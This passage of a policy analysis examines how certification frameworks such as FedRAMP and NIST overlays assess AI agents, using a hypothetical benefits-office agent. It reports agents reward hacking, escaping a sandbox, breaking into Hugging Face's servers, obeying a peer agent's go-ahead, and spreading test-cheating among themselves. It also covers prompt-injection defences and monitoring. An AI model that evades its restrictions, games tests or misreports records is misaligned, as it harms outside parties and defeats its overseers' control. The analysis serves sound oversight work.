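Some designs try to prevent the confusion itself by separating the office's instructions from the text that strangers send. The simplest version that Reddy and Gujral discuss puts labels around outside text and tells the model never to follow commands in that text. This is easy to implement, but it depends on the model's behaviour, so an assessor would also have to test whether the model respects the labels.

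A stricter version sorts sources by how much the company trusts them and draws each answer from a single level. If Copilot had never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak would have failed however cleverly the attacker wrote the email. Copilot would also have missed anything useful in those emails. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge this loss but do not measure it, and they leave open which combinations of restrictions can give guarantees without making a product much less useful. The benefits office could not adopt the rule, because every email it answers comes from outside and concerns an internal record.

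Mostafavi recommends dividing the work between two models, an inspector and an executor, and lists added delay, extra model use and more computing among the drawbacks of such defences. In one version that would suit the benefits office, a model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with fields for the claim number, the type of request (chosen from a fixed list), and any new contact or bank details. A program checks that each entry has the right format. The model that makes the tool calls receives only the form, which has no field for an injected instruction to look up somebody else.

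The form makes the agent less flexible than the office wanted. An email in which a claimant spends four paragraphs explaining why her situation is unusual does not fit a fixed list of requests, so it has to go to a caseworker. If one email in ten were like hers, caseworkers would receive 200 a day. At five minutes each, that is about 17 hours of work, or two full-time staff. The office could measure the real share in advance by running a month of old emails through the form and counting the ones that do not fit.

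The former partner's request to change bank details meets all the form's requirements because it has a valid claim number and a correctly formatted account number.

### Where useful and harmful actions need the same permission

Containment works best against actions the office never wants. It becomes difficult or impossible when a harmful action needs the same permission as a useful one.

| Possible harm | Restriction outside the model | Cost to the office | What can still go wrong |
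|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a record | No deletion tool | None, because the job involves no deletion | The agent can overwrite entries |
| The agent sends one claimant's record to another | Replies go only to the email address on file, and a caseworker confirms new addresses | Delays for claimants with a new address | Someone else can read the claimant's mailbox |
| The agent enters an impostor's bank account | A caseworker approves every change of bank details | About 20 approvals a day | The impostor deceives the caseworker too |
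| The agent gives a claimant wrong advice | A caseworker reads every reply | Most of the time the agent was meant to save | The caseworker misses the error |
| The agent overlooks an appeal | A program forwards every email that contains the word "appeal" | Some needless forwarding | The claimant uses other words |

Requiring a caseworker's approval works for bank details but is hard to extend to everything else the agent does. If a third of the emails led to a change in a record, caseworkers would have 667 changes to approve each day. At five minutes each, this would take 56 hours, the work of seven people. Caseworkers could approve changes faster, but if they spent only a few seconds on each, they would probably approve some bad ones.

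Wrong advice is even harder to catch. Suppose the agent tells the claimant who moved that she will keep her housing supplement, when she will lose it. The tool call is the same as it would be for a correct answer, with the same address and the same record. A program could catch the mistake only if it could work out the right answer itself, and the office would not need a model for a question that simple.

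The overlooked appeal is a problem for the containment argument's first step, which assumes that harm requires a tool call. If the agent mistakes an appeal for a general complaint and sends only a polite acknowledgement, the claimant may miss a deadline because the agent did not process the appeal. Limiting the agent's permissions would not prevent this, because permissions can only block actions.

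An assessor can express the division of labour as a formula. If the office receives *N* emails a day, the agent mishandles a share *p* of them, and each mistake does harm of at most *h*, the expected harm is at most *N* × *p* × *h* a day. Containment lowers *h*, for example by confining each run to one record. The value of *p* does not matter for harms that containment removes entirely, but it matters a great deal for wrong advice. An assessor who assumes the worst about the model has to set *p* at 100%, which would mean 2,000 wrong answers a day, and no official would authorize the agent on that basis.

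## Harm from an agent acting on its own

The benefits agent can overlook an appeal or give a claimant wrong advice even if nobody attacks it. How much harm it does before anyone notices depends partly on its autonomy. Companies use that term loosely, but an assessor can make it more precise by measuring how many steps the agent takes without human review, to what extent it chooses its own methods, and how many of its actions the office can reverse.

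The benefits agent makes about 6,000 tool calls a day. If caseworkers approve 20 changes of bank details a day and nothing else, there is one human review for every 300 tool calls. To measure how much the agent chooses its own means, the office could count the different sequences of tool calls in a month of logs and check how many its staff had expected. An agent with three tools has few options, but one that writes and runs its own programs can try almost anything its computer allows.

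Looking up a case changes nothing. The office can undo an update if the case system keeps the old values, but it can't recall a reply, so the agent takes about 2,000 irreversible actions a day. An update can also become irreversible later, such as when a payment goes out to a wrong account number.

The number of unreviewed steps is likely to grow, because models can finish much longer tasks than they could two years ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on newer and harder tasks, and reports that time horizons on METR's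 largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

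A time horizon is also a poor guide to reliability, since the model fails half the tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Each of the benefits office's emails takes a caseworker only five minutes, but longer horizons matter if the office starts giving the agent bigger jobs, such as three days' worth of disputed claims, and checks only the result.

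### Mistakes, forbidden means and attacks

An agent can make a mistake or pursue its goal in ways its users would reject, or an attacker can turn it against them. Any of these could produce the same false entry in a case record, but each requires a different test.

| What went wrong | Example at the benefits office | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | It misreads the date a claimant moved and ends her housing supplement | A large sample of ordinary emails |
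| The agent used forbidden means | Told to close every case within a day, it records a missing proof of rent as received | Tasks it can't finish honestly, with a shortcut available |
| An attacker turned the agent | An email gets it to send out somebody else's record | Attacks by skilled testers |

A very capable agent may handle thousands of ordinary emails correctly and still use forbidden means when it can't complete a task honestly. Researchers have studied this mostly as reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

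### The Hugging Face incident

Reward hacking led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

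The agents got around both restrictions. They left notes for one another on an internal service, reached the internet and looked for the answers there. Of the tasks they discussed in their notes, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. They inferred that Hugging Face's systems might hold solutions, and between July 10 and 12 they broke in and ran code on dozens of the company's servers.

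By then, most of the agents had already worked out the right answer from the test's published code. They had also read that the grader would check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking a real company was outside their task. One stopped for that reason, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. The agent that resumed fits two rows of the table. It used forbidden means, and it obeyed an instruction from an agent with no authority over it, though no human attacker had written the instruction.

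Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not know whose agent it was. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, about as many as the tool calls the benefits agent makes in three days.

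OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. A team at OpenAI had already seen agents leaving notes and reaching the internet in late May. After an outage, security staff opened an incident on July 5 and later rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders of that response did not realise what the notes meant. By July 8, the agents were exchanging notes again.

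OpenAI has since quarantined the main model, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The research groups METR and Redwood Research carried out an independent investigation. In a September 9 letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to list all similar incidents and say whether it had withheld information from the two groups.

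### A wiki and several government websites

More cases came to light that month. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used the site to share tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

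On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported that the agents had read public information from the Census Bureau and from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to nonpublic information and no changes to the SEC's systems.

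The research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on an Education Department website and failed. The department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also described activity on the sites of other federal agencies and five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

Most of the evidence on such incidents comes from what companies choose to publish, so it is hard to tell how common they are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but this may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

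### From a test system to a government service

The Hugging Face break-in involved models under test, not the certified service that agencies use. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests to measure their full ability, and left out the safeguards it gives customers. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and agencies got access to GPT-5.6 models the following month.

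OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. This helps the defenders of existing frameworks, because an assessor can check which software and instructions a service uses. But an official also needs to know the remaining rate, which depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold drop from 50%, for example, leaves 0.5%. The benefits office would also write some of the instructions, so OpenAI's result may not apply to the office's agent.

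An authorizing official can infer from the incident that current models can act this way with no attacker involved, but not how often the certified service would do so. The benefits agent has three tools and cannot run programs, so it has no obvious way to copy what the test agents did. A coding agent connected to an agency's network would be much more like the test agents.

The incident also weakens the containment argument, which relies on restrictions that hold whatever the model outputs. OpenAI had tested and validated the restricted environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. In separate incidents at outside testing companies, which OpenAI also described, the models had internet access because somebody had misconfigured the environment. Ordinary security assessors are good at finding misconfigurations, but they are less likely to find a flaw that the software's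 own maker has missed.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

OpenAI said one of the causes of the incident was that agents adopted one another's goals. Vaid (2026) examined a similar effect in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where each agent is counted once for each round it worked. Of the six commercial models, five came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for about four-fifths of the agents.

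Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code just to satisfy them, and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments:

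| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own problem | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record). Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

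Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An accepted cheat shows other agents a method that works, so some agents may have copied it mainly for that reason and not because it was approved. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about casework, but good evidence that other agents' work can change how a model behaves.

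Vaid concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses the problem, which is true of the usual kind of test. In one experiment, none of 155 agents that started with an empty record cheated. The 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the cheating rate at about 2%, yet agents running on the same model cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. The bound applies only to agents that start with an empty record.

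An assessor could discover this without a large group of agents. In many of the experiments, a single agent read a file that Vaid had prepared as the teammate's work. One sentence in the instructions could also be enough to lead an agent to cheat. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. So an assessor can test one agent at a time, provided the test includes the kind of material that other agents would leave for it.

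Measuring how far a habit spreads takes many agents. Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

At the benefits office, runs of the agent might share notes about cases. If one run marks a missing proof of rent as received and notes that the case system accepted the entry, later runs may read the note and do the same. The office could test for this by planting such a note before a trial run.

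### Harm that the three properties leave out

Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe some of this harm well. Hugging Face's loss of confidentiality is a clear example. OpenAI stated that the events had not affected its customers' data or the functioning and availability of its products. This can be true despite Hugging Face's loss because the statement concerns only OpenAI's systems. Similarly, a provider whose agent damaged an outsider's website could have no loss to report within FedRAMP's assessment scope, which centres on federal customers' data.

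A wrong decision about a benefit is harder to classify. Suppose the agent misreads a claimant's moving date and ends her housing supplement. The agent had permission to end it, the log is complete, and the case record correctly states that the supplement has ended. An assessor could call the entry an improper change, and so a loss of integrity. That fits the former partner's account number, which makes the record false, but here the record accurately reports a bad decision. If integrity also required every decision to be right, it would cover all of the office's work, and an assessor would have to decide claims to check it.

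Federal information security law, under which FedRAMP operates, treats an event as an incident if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority. An event also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". The break-in at Hugging Face meets both conditions. The wrongly ended supplement probably meets neither, because the agent was allowed to decide the case and, as far as anyone can tell from the log, followed the office's procedures.

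The false proof of rent falls in between. The entry is untrue, but whether it is an incident may depend on the office's written rules. If the acceptable use policy forbids the agent to record a document that is not on file, a false entry violates the policy and counts under the second part. The office could write such rules without waiting for FedRAMP, but it would still have to find violations, for example by comparing entries with the documents on file.

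The definition gives a provider less guidance on misbehaviour that it discovers in its own tests and that affects no customer's data. According to CTech, OpenAI said after the wiki episode that AI companies still lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developers' intentions. An agency considering a product would want to know about such episodes, but it may not learn of them under a rule based on harm to its own data.

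### Agents as insiders

Organisations have long had to deal with trusted people who misuse their access. SP 800-53 includes controls for insider threat programmes, screening staff, separating duties and monitoring accounts for unusual use. Defenders of the existing frameworks can argue that an agent is one more insider. Several of these controls limit harm even when nobody knows why a person behaves badly, which helps with a model whose behaviour nobody can fully explain.

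There is good evidence that some security controls work on agents. Monitoring caught the intruder at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses on its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Separation of duties can work even between copies of the same model. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the agents it checked approved only 1 of 172 cheats.

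Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A caseworker who opened 2,000 records in a day would set off an alarm, but for the agent this is a normal day. The office can define unusual use from the agent's own history, but if the agent has handled one type of claim wrongly since its first day, those mistakes will look normal. Insider programmes also look for warning signs such as resentment or debt, and rely on people's fear of losing their jobs or going to prison. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no grudge against it. Hugging Face's chief executive told reporters he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

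Revoking an agent's credentials may not end its access the way closing a dismissed employee's account usually does. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials when it rebuilt its internal service, and they still found another way to reach the internet. If an office switches off a misbehaving agent that answers all 2,000 of its emails, it needs staff who can take over that work.

Screening is the control that agents most obviously lack. SP 800-53 requires organisations to screen individuals before giving them access to a system. An employer checks a caseworker's background before granting access to every claimant's record, for example, but a model has no employment history to check. The nearest substitute is evidence of what the model did in earlier tests and deployments, especially when it could not finish a task honestly.

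## Changing the model after authorization

Test results for a model help the benefits office only while the agent still runs on that model. The provider can replace the model overnight and leave the rest of the agent unchanged, including its three tools, its permissions and its logs. The office's authorizing official then knows nothing about how the new model behaves.

FedRAMP would treat an agent with a new model as the same system, because its certification covers a named cloud service and not a particular model. For the official, whether an assessor's finding still applies depends on the evidence behind it. The finding that the agent cannot delete records is based on the tools it has, so it holds for any model. The finding that the agent mishandles fewer than 1% of ordinary emails is based on 300 test emails processed by the old model, so it no longer applies once the new one is in use.

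The model is one of five things that can change an agent's behaviour while the infrastructure stays the same.

| What changes | Who changes it | Example at the benefits office | Notice the provider owes under FedRAMP's change rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider or its supplier | A newer version starts answering emails | Usually a notice afterwards |
| The instructions | The office or the provider | A manager adds "close every case within a day" | None if the office makes the edit |
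| The tools | The office, the provider or an outside company | A translation company rewrites its tool's description | Depends on who connected the tool |
| The memory | The agent, as it works | A note records that the case system accepts a missing proof of rent | None |
| The material it reads | Anyone who writes in | Emails arrive in the week after a flood | None |

Small edits can matter a lot. Vaid found that one added sentence led many more agents to cheat. FedRAMP's change rules bind providers, so they would not apply if a manager at the office added such a sentence. The office's own controls might apply, because control CM-4 in SP 800-53 covers analysing how a change affects security. But staff may not think of editing prose as changing a system.

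### FedRAMP's four types of change

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets the rules on significant changes for providers in Classes B, C and D. A change is significant if it is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. The provider classifies each significant change by checking four types in a fixed order and choosing the first that fits.

| Type | What it covers | Notice to agencies and FedRAMP |
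|---|---|---|
| Class change | A change likely to move the whole service to another certification class | The provider needs a new assessment |
| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance, such as patching | None |
| Transformative | A change with substantive risks that somebody must assess in depth | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and again of verifying the result |
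| Adaptive | Everything else | Within 10 business days after finishing |

Each notice has to give the type of change and the provider's reasons for choosing it, the effect on customers, a plan for checking the affected indicators or controls, and a copy of the impact analysis. In an emergency, the provider may make any change first and supply the notices afterwards.

The provider classifies each change itself. It must keep records of its reasoning for FedRAMP to inspect on request, but it does not have to send them to agencies. If it decides that a change is routine, the benefits office will probably never hear about it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the quarterly reports agencies receive must list transformative changes, but the reports need not list adaptive ones.

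### Two examples involving AI

FedRAMP gives examples of each type, and two concern AI. Its adaptive example is "adding models to existing approved AI services", provided that this does not expose federal customer data to new services. Its transformative example is adding an AI-based capability that affects customer data differently from existing ones, for instance by using a new outside service or training on the data.

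The two differ in what happens to the data. That is a sensible test for confidentiality, because a new supplier that receives claimants' medical details is a risk whatever its model does, but it is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent's provider rents its models from a cloud company that already hosts several developers' models within the certified service. The provider could switch to another developer's model without sending data anywhere new, so the change would fit the adaptive example. Yet the new model might be far easier to attack, since vulnerability varied widely among the models in the Gray Swan competition. Moving the same model to a different hosting company would look transformative, although the agent would behave much as before.

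FedRAMP defines the types of change by risk, so its definitions can classify a change differently from its examples. A transformative change introduces substantive security risks that need in-depth assessment, and an adaptive change does not. If a provider tested a new model and found that it obeyed injected instructions five times as often as the old one, the change would be transformative under the definitions, wherever the data went. The correct classification depends on a test that the rules do not require, and a provider that did not run it could follow the adaptive example in good faith.

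Earlier drafts might have treated a new model more strictly. In April 2025, FedRAMP proposed to define a transformative change as one that "adds, replaces, or removes major components and functionality". An agent's model is surely a major component, so replacing it would probably have been a transformative change, and the provider would have needed an outside assessor to agree first. FedRAMP's May 2025 draft guidance had neither AI example. Both examples are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, the version for the 20x pilot, and in the 2026 rules, which only recommend an assessor's review for transformative changes. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) lists no change to the examples or the notice periods up to December 1.

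### A new model overnight

Suppose the benefits agent's provider adds a newer model within the certified service and routes the office's emails to it. This matches the adaptive example, so the provider has 10 business days to notify the office. By that deadline, the agent may have handled 20,000 emails and made 60,000 tool calls. If the old model mishandled 0.1% of emails and the new one mishandles 1%, the agent will have mishandled about 200 emails instead of 20.

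A provider may not have to give even that notice. FedRAMP's examples of routine changes include deploying "normal fixes and improvements as part of a regular development cycle". A provider could hardly describe a new generation of model that way, given the specific example about adding models. But a provider that adjusts its existing model every few weeks and keeps the name could fairly argue that it owes no notice.

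After an adaptive change, FedRAMP expects the provider to verify that existing functions still work and that the configuration is still secure. The provider of the benefits agent would check that tool calls still work, that the data is still encrypted and that nobody has gained extra access. "Existing functionality" could also include answering claimants correctly, and a careful provider will test that too. However, the rules don't set a number of test emails or an error rate at which the provider would have to go back to the old model.

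Nobody has to measure how often the new model obeys instructions injected into an email or gives wrong advice, or check whether it records missing documents as received when it is under pressure to close cases. The provider could run general tests for all of these, but the results for this office also depend on the instructions its staff wrote and the mail it gets.

The federal guidance that FedRAMP cites calls for a new authorization when an event raises the risk above the level the authorizing official accepted. A new model might do so, but the official cannot tell without measuring the risk. The office could rerun its 500 emails in the style of a former partner, a quarter of a day's work for the agent, and compare the results with those from the old model. To do this promptly, the office has to know that the model has changed. If its logs record which model handled each email, it can find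 out the next morning without waiting for the notice.

### GPT-5.6 in a certified service

OpenAI's government service changed in this way in July 2026. When OpenAI announced the service's Moderate certification in April, the service offered models including GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9. News that agencies could use it appeared in August, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Kelley that federal customers had received the models one day after the public, under the existing certification. In late July, several of the models became available to all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services.

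The government had reviewed GPT-5.6 before its release, though not through FedRAMP. On June 2, the Trump administration had introduced a voluntary check for the most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that OpenAI first gave the models only to about 20 partners, each individually approved by the government, and that CAISI ran further tests before the wider release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve the model, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the talks (Stan, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, 2026).

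This was far more scrutiny than FedRAMP requires for a new model, but it mainly concerned the danger to the public from the model's skills in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), said GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. The benefits office would need to know other things, such as how often the model follows instructions in a stranger's email. CAISI has tested agents for this before and may have done so again, but the press accounts do not mention it. The check also covers only the most capable models, so a provider that switched its agent to an older or cheaper model to save money would probably not trigger it.

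Federal customers received GPT-5.6 on July 10, the day the Hugging Face break-in began. Kelley does not report how OpenAI classified the new models or when it notified agencies. If OpenAI treated them as an adaptive change completed on July 10, a notice on July 24, three days after it disclosed its models' part in the break-in, would have been on time.

New models now come out much more often than annual assessments take place. By October 26, GPT-6.1 Terra was reaching business customers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says government customers may get some models later, but lists every flagship GPT model in the commercial API as available in the FedRAMP version. An agency could therefore use several generations of models between two independent assessments.

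The same page lists automations and a "Work mode" among the government desktop app's features. Features that let a model act on an agency's files fit the transformative example better than a new model does, because they can affect customer data in a new way.

### Notice instead of approval

Before 2026, the rules would have slowed the overnight replacement considerably. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which describes the older process, already classed added models as adaptive. But the agency's authorizing official had to approve an adaptive change before an assessor tested it, and make a second decision after the tests. In *Delivering Significant Change*, published in February 2026, FedRAMP announced that providers no longer had to ask permission to improve their own services.

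FedRAMP had good reasons for the change. In a 2023 statement that FedRAMP (2025) later quoted, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained that a change request took 4 to 12 months and kept agencies from getting current software. The April 2025 draft called the old process a "devastating bottleneck" that raised costs, made security worse, and encouraged companies to run separate versions of their products for the government. FedRAMP argued that an agency that authorizes a cloud service should expect the provider to keep improving it, and that no single agency should block improvements that others may use.

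For ordinary software, the security argument is strong. Known flaws become more dangerous as more attackers learn of them. FedRAMP's director cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that providers must prepare for attacks moving at AI speed (Nextgov/FCW, *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out*, 2026). FedRAMP's new rules on detecting and fixing vulnerabilities are mandatory from December 7, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

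The argument partly applies to models. A model becomes less safe after its test because people keep finding new attacks that work on it, as CAISI's testers did. If an agency waited a year for each approval, attackers would have that time to study the model it was still running.

But a software patch removes a flaw that the provider can name, while a new model changes the agent's behaviour everywhere and may be worse in some respects. Claude Opus 5, for example, was much less resistant to the stronger Shade attacker than Claude Sonnet 5. Earlier warning of ordinary model replacements would not delay urgent repairs, because FedRAMP exempts routine patches from notice and lets providers make emergency changes before giving notice.

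FedRAMP's point about a single agency blocking everyone else is a good argument against a veto, but a much weaker one against advance notice. Notice would let the benefits office run its 500 emails before the replacement while other agencies went ahead. This would work best if the provider kept the old model available for a few weeks. The April 2025 draft similarly recommended that providers automatically opt agencies out of transformative changes where possible, but the 2026 change rules dropped that recommendation.

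FedRAMP also wanted officials to stop reviewing complex engineering decisions that providers and assessors understand better. That makes sense when a provider replaces a database, because the provider can itself check that the new one returns the same records. The reasoning is weaker for a model, because the office often knows better than the provider what a correct reply to a claimant looks like.

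The case for abolishing advance approval also holds for models, but it does not justify telling agencies only after the new model is in use. The White House policy behind the change called for a process without advance approval and for enough "visibility and information" for the government to keep its confidence in a system. A notice that arrives two weeks late, with no results on the model's behaviour, provides little of that visibility or information.

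The office might try to get earlier notice through its contract. The April 2025 draft expressly left such agreements in force. But under the 2026 rules, a demand for test results on each new model would probably count as a request for extra information, and the office would have to show a "demonstrable need".

### Changes between SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits

A private company that uses the same agent usually has less information about model changes. SOC 2 covers change management, so the auditor can check whether the provider followed its own procedures for approving and testing a new model. But if the provider replaces the model the day after the period covered by a Type II report ends, the first report to cover the change may come a year later.

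Under ISO/IEC 27001, a provider can change the model without changing its management system, and the certificate normally remains valid. At the next surveillance audit, the auditor may review how the provider handled the replacement. Unlike FedRAMP, neither scheme sets a fixed deadline for telling customers about a new model. A private buyer can write a deadline into its contract, along with a right to test the new model first, and has no "demonstrable need" rule to satisfy.

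## Control overlays and AI-specific certificates

The existing criteria could be extended to cover a model's behaviour. NIST's standard way of making such additions is a control overlay, which adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. According to NIST, overlay writers can select controls from SP 800-53, reword them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to run a scan. The benefits office would still follow the usual seven steps, but with controls meant for AI agents.

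NIST proposed a series of Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) in August 2025. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes managing AI risks with methods similar to those for any other software. The overlays are therefore a good test of the view that existing frameworks only need extending.

### One control, before and after

The general text of control CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse how a change might affect security and privacy before making it. If the benefits agent's provider wanted to switch models, it could meet this requirement by confirming that claimants' data would stay where it is and that nobody would gain new access.

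In an annotated outline for a workshop, NIST (2026) drafted a version of CM-4 for predictive AI, such as a program that scores job applicants. NIST notes that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it expands the analysis to the machine-learning software, the data that feeds the model, and "model behavior and overall risk". A provider that followed this version would have to consider whether the new model treats claimants' emails differently before switching to it.

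But NIST put the new text where it has little force. A control in SP 800-53 has a requirement and a discussion, which explains the requirement without adding to it. NIST rewrote the discussion for all 11 sample controls in the outline and filled in a value for one, but didn't change any of the requirements. An assessor could use the new discussion of CM-4 to justify a question about the model, but a provider could answer with one sentence about better benchmark scores and still claim to have met the control.

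The value that NIST filled in is for RA-5, the control on vulnerability scanning. The catalogue lets an organisation choose when to scan, while the outline recommends scanning at deployment, at risk-based intervals, and after "significant AI model or pipeline changes". A scan after an overnight model replacement would help if it covered the model's responses, but the discussion mentions only software frameworks, libraries, computing resources and model files. Scanning those for flaws would not reveal whether the model follows instructions in a stranger's email.

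The control on quality metrics, SA-15(1), comes closest to a test of behaviour. In the outline, the metrics can include benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that does not meet them. The benefits office could set a maximum attack success rate and reject any model that exceeded it. It would have to choose the test carefully, because CAISI's new attacks succeeded far more often than the known ones. The office would also have to add SA-15(1) itself, because the control is not in the standard selection for moderate-impact systems.

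NIST lists nearly 50 more controls that it may include. One is to analyse changes in a separate test environment, where the office could run its 500 emails before a new model goes live. The list also includes penetration testing, output filtering and restricting inputs to trusted sources, though the last is less useful to an office whose job is to answer strangers. NIST also invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so it could still add a requirement to measure what a model does.

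### The volume on agents

NIST plans five reports, in this order:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using AI agents, both single agents and several together |

The schedule has slipped. NIST first planned to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it planned to have drafts of the first two reports out by the third fiscal quarter, which ended on June 30. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline when it was last updated on October 20, 2026. (The new name follows an executive order of September 29, which directs federal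 agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, for what they used to call "artificial intelligence".) NIST intends to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. An agency authorizing an agent in December 2026 therefore has no overlay for it.

NIST cannot simply reuse the predictive volume for agents. The volume's draft guidance for one control on malicious code recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programs catch attempts to inject commands into a database. This check suits a program that scores sensor readings, which has no reason to accept commands in its data, but the benefits agent reads emails full of legitimate instructions.

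The plan treats a single agent and several agents working together as separate uses. This is sensible because Vaid found that agents can learn to cheat from one another's work. The benefits agent might fall between the two, because it is a single agent whose later runs may read notes left by earlier ones.

Even a finished overlay will be voluntary. The benefits office could adopt it for its own authorization, which uses SP 800-53 controls directly, but could not count on its provider to do the same. FedRAMP would have to turn the overlay's additions into indicators to reach providers under 20x. It will close Rev5 to new applicants in 2027, the same year NIST hopes to finish the series.

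### Harm without an attack

NIST describes the overlays as "protecting the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users". Like FedRAMP's framing, this does not easily cover a case in which an agent wrongly ends a housing supplement while acting within its permissions.

The method for writing the overlays narrows them further. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, matches the attacks to controls, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and then adapts the selection to each use. Every sample control ends with the reference numbers of the attacks it addresses. A misread moving date is not an attack, so this procedure would not lead NIST to a control for it. The draft of CM-4 mentions bias and accuracy, however, which suggests that NIST is willing to look beyond attacks where a control allows it.

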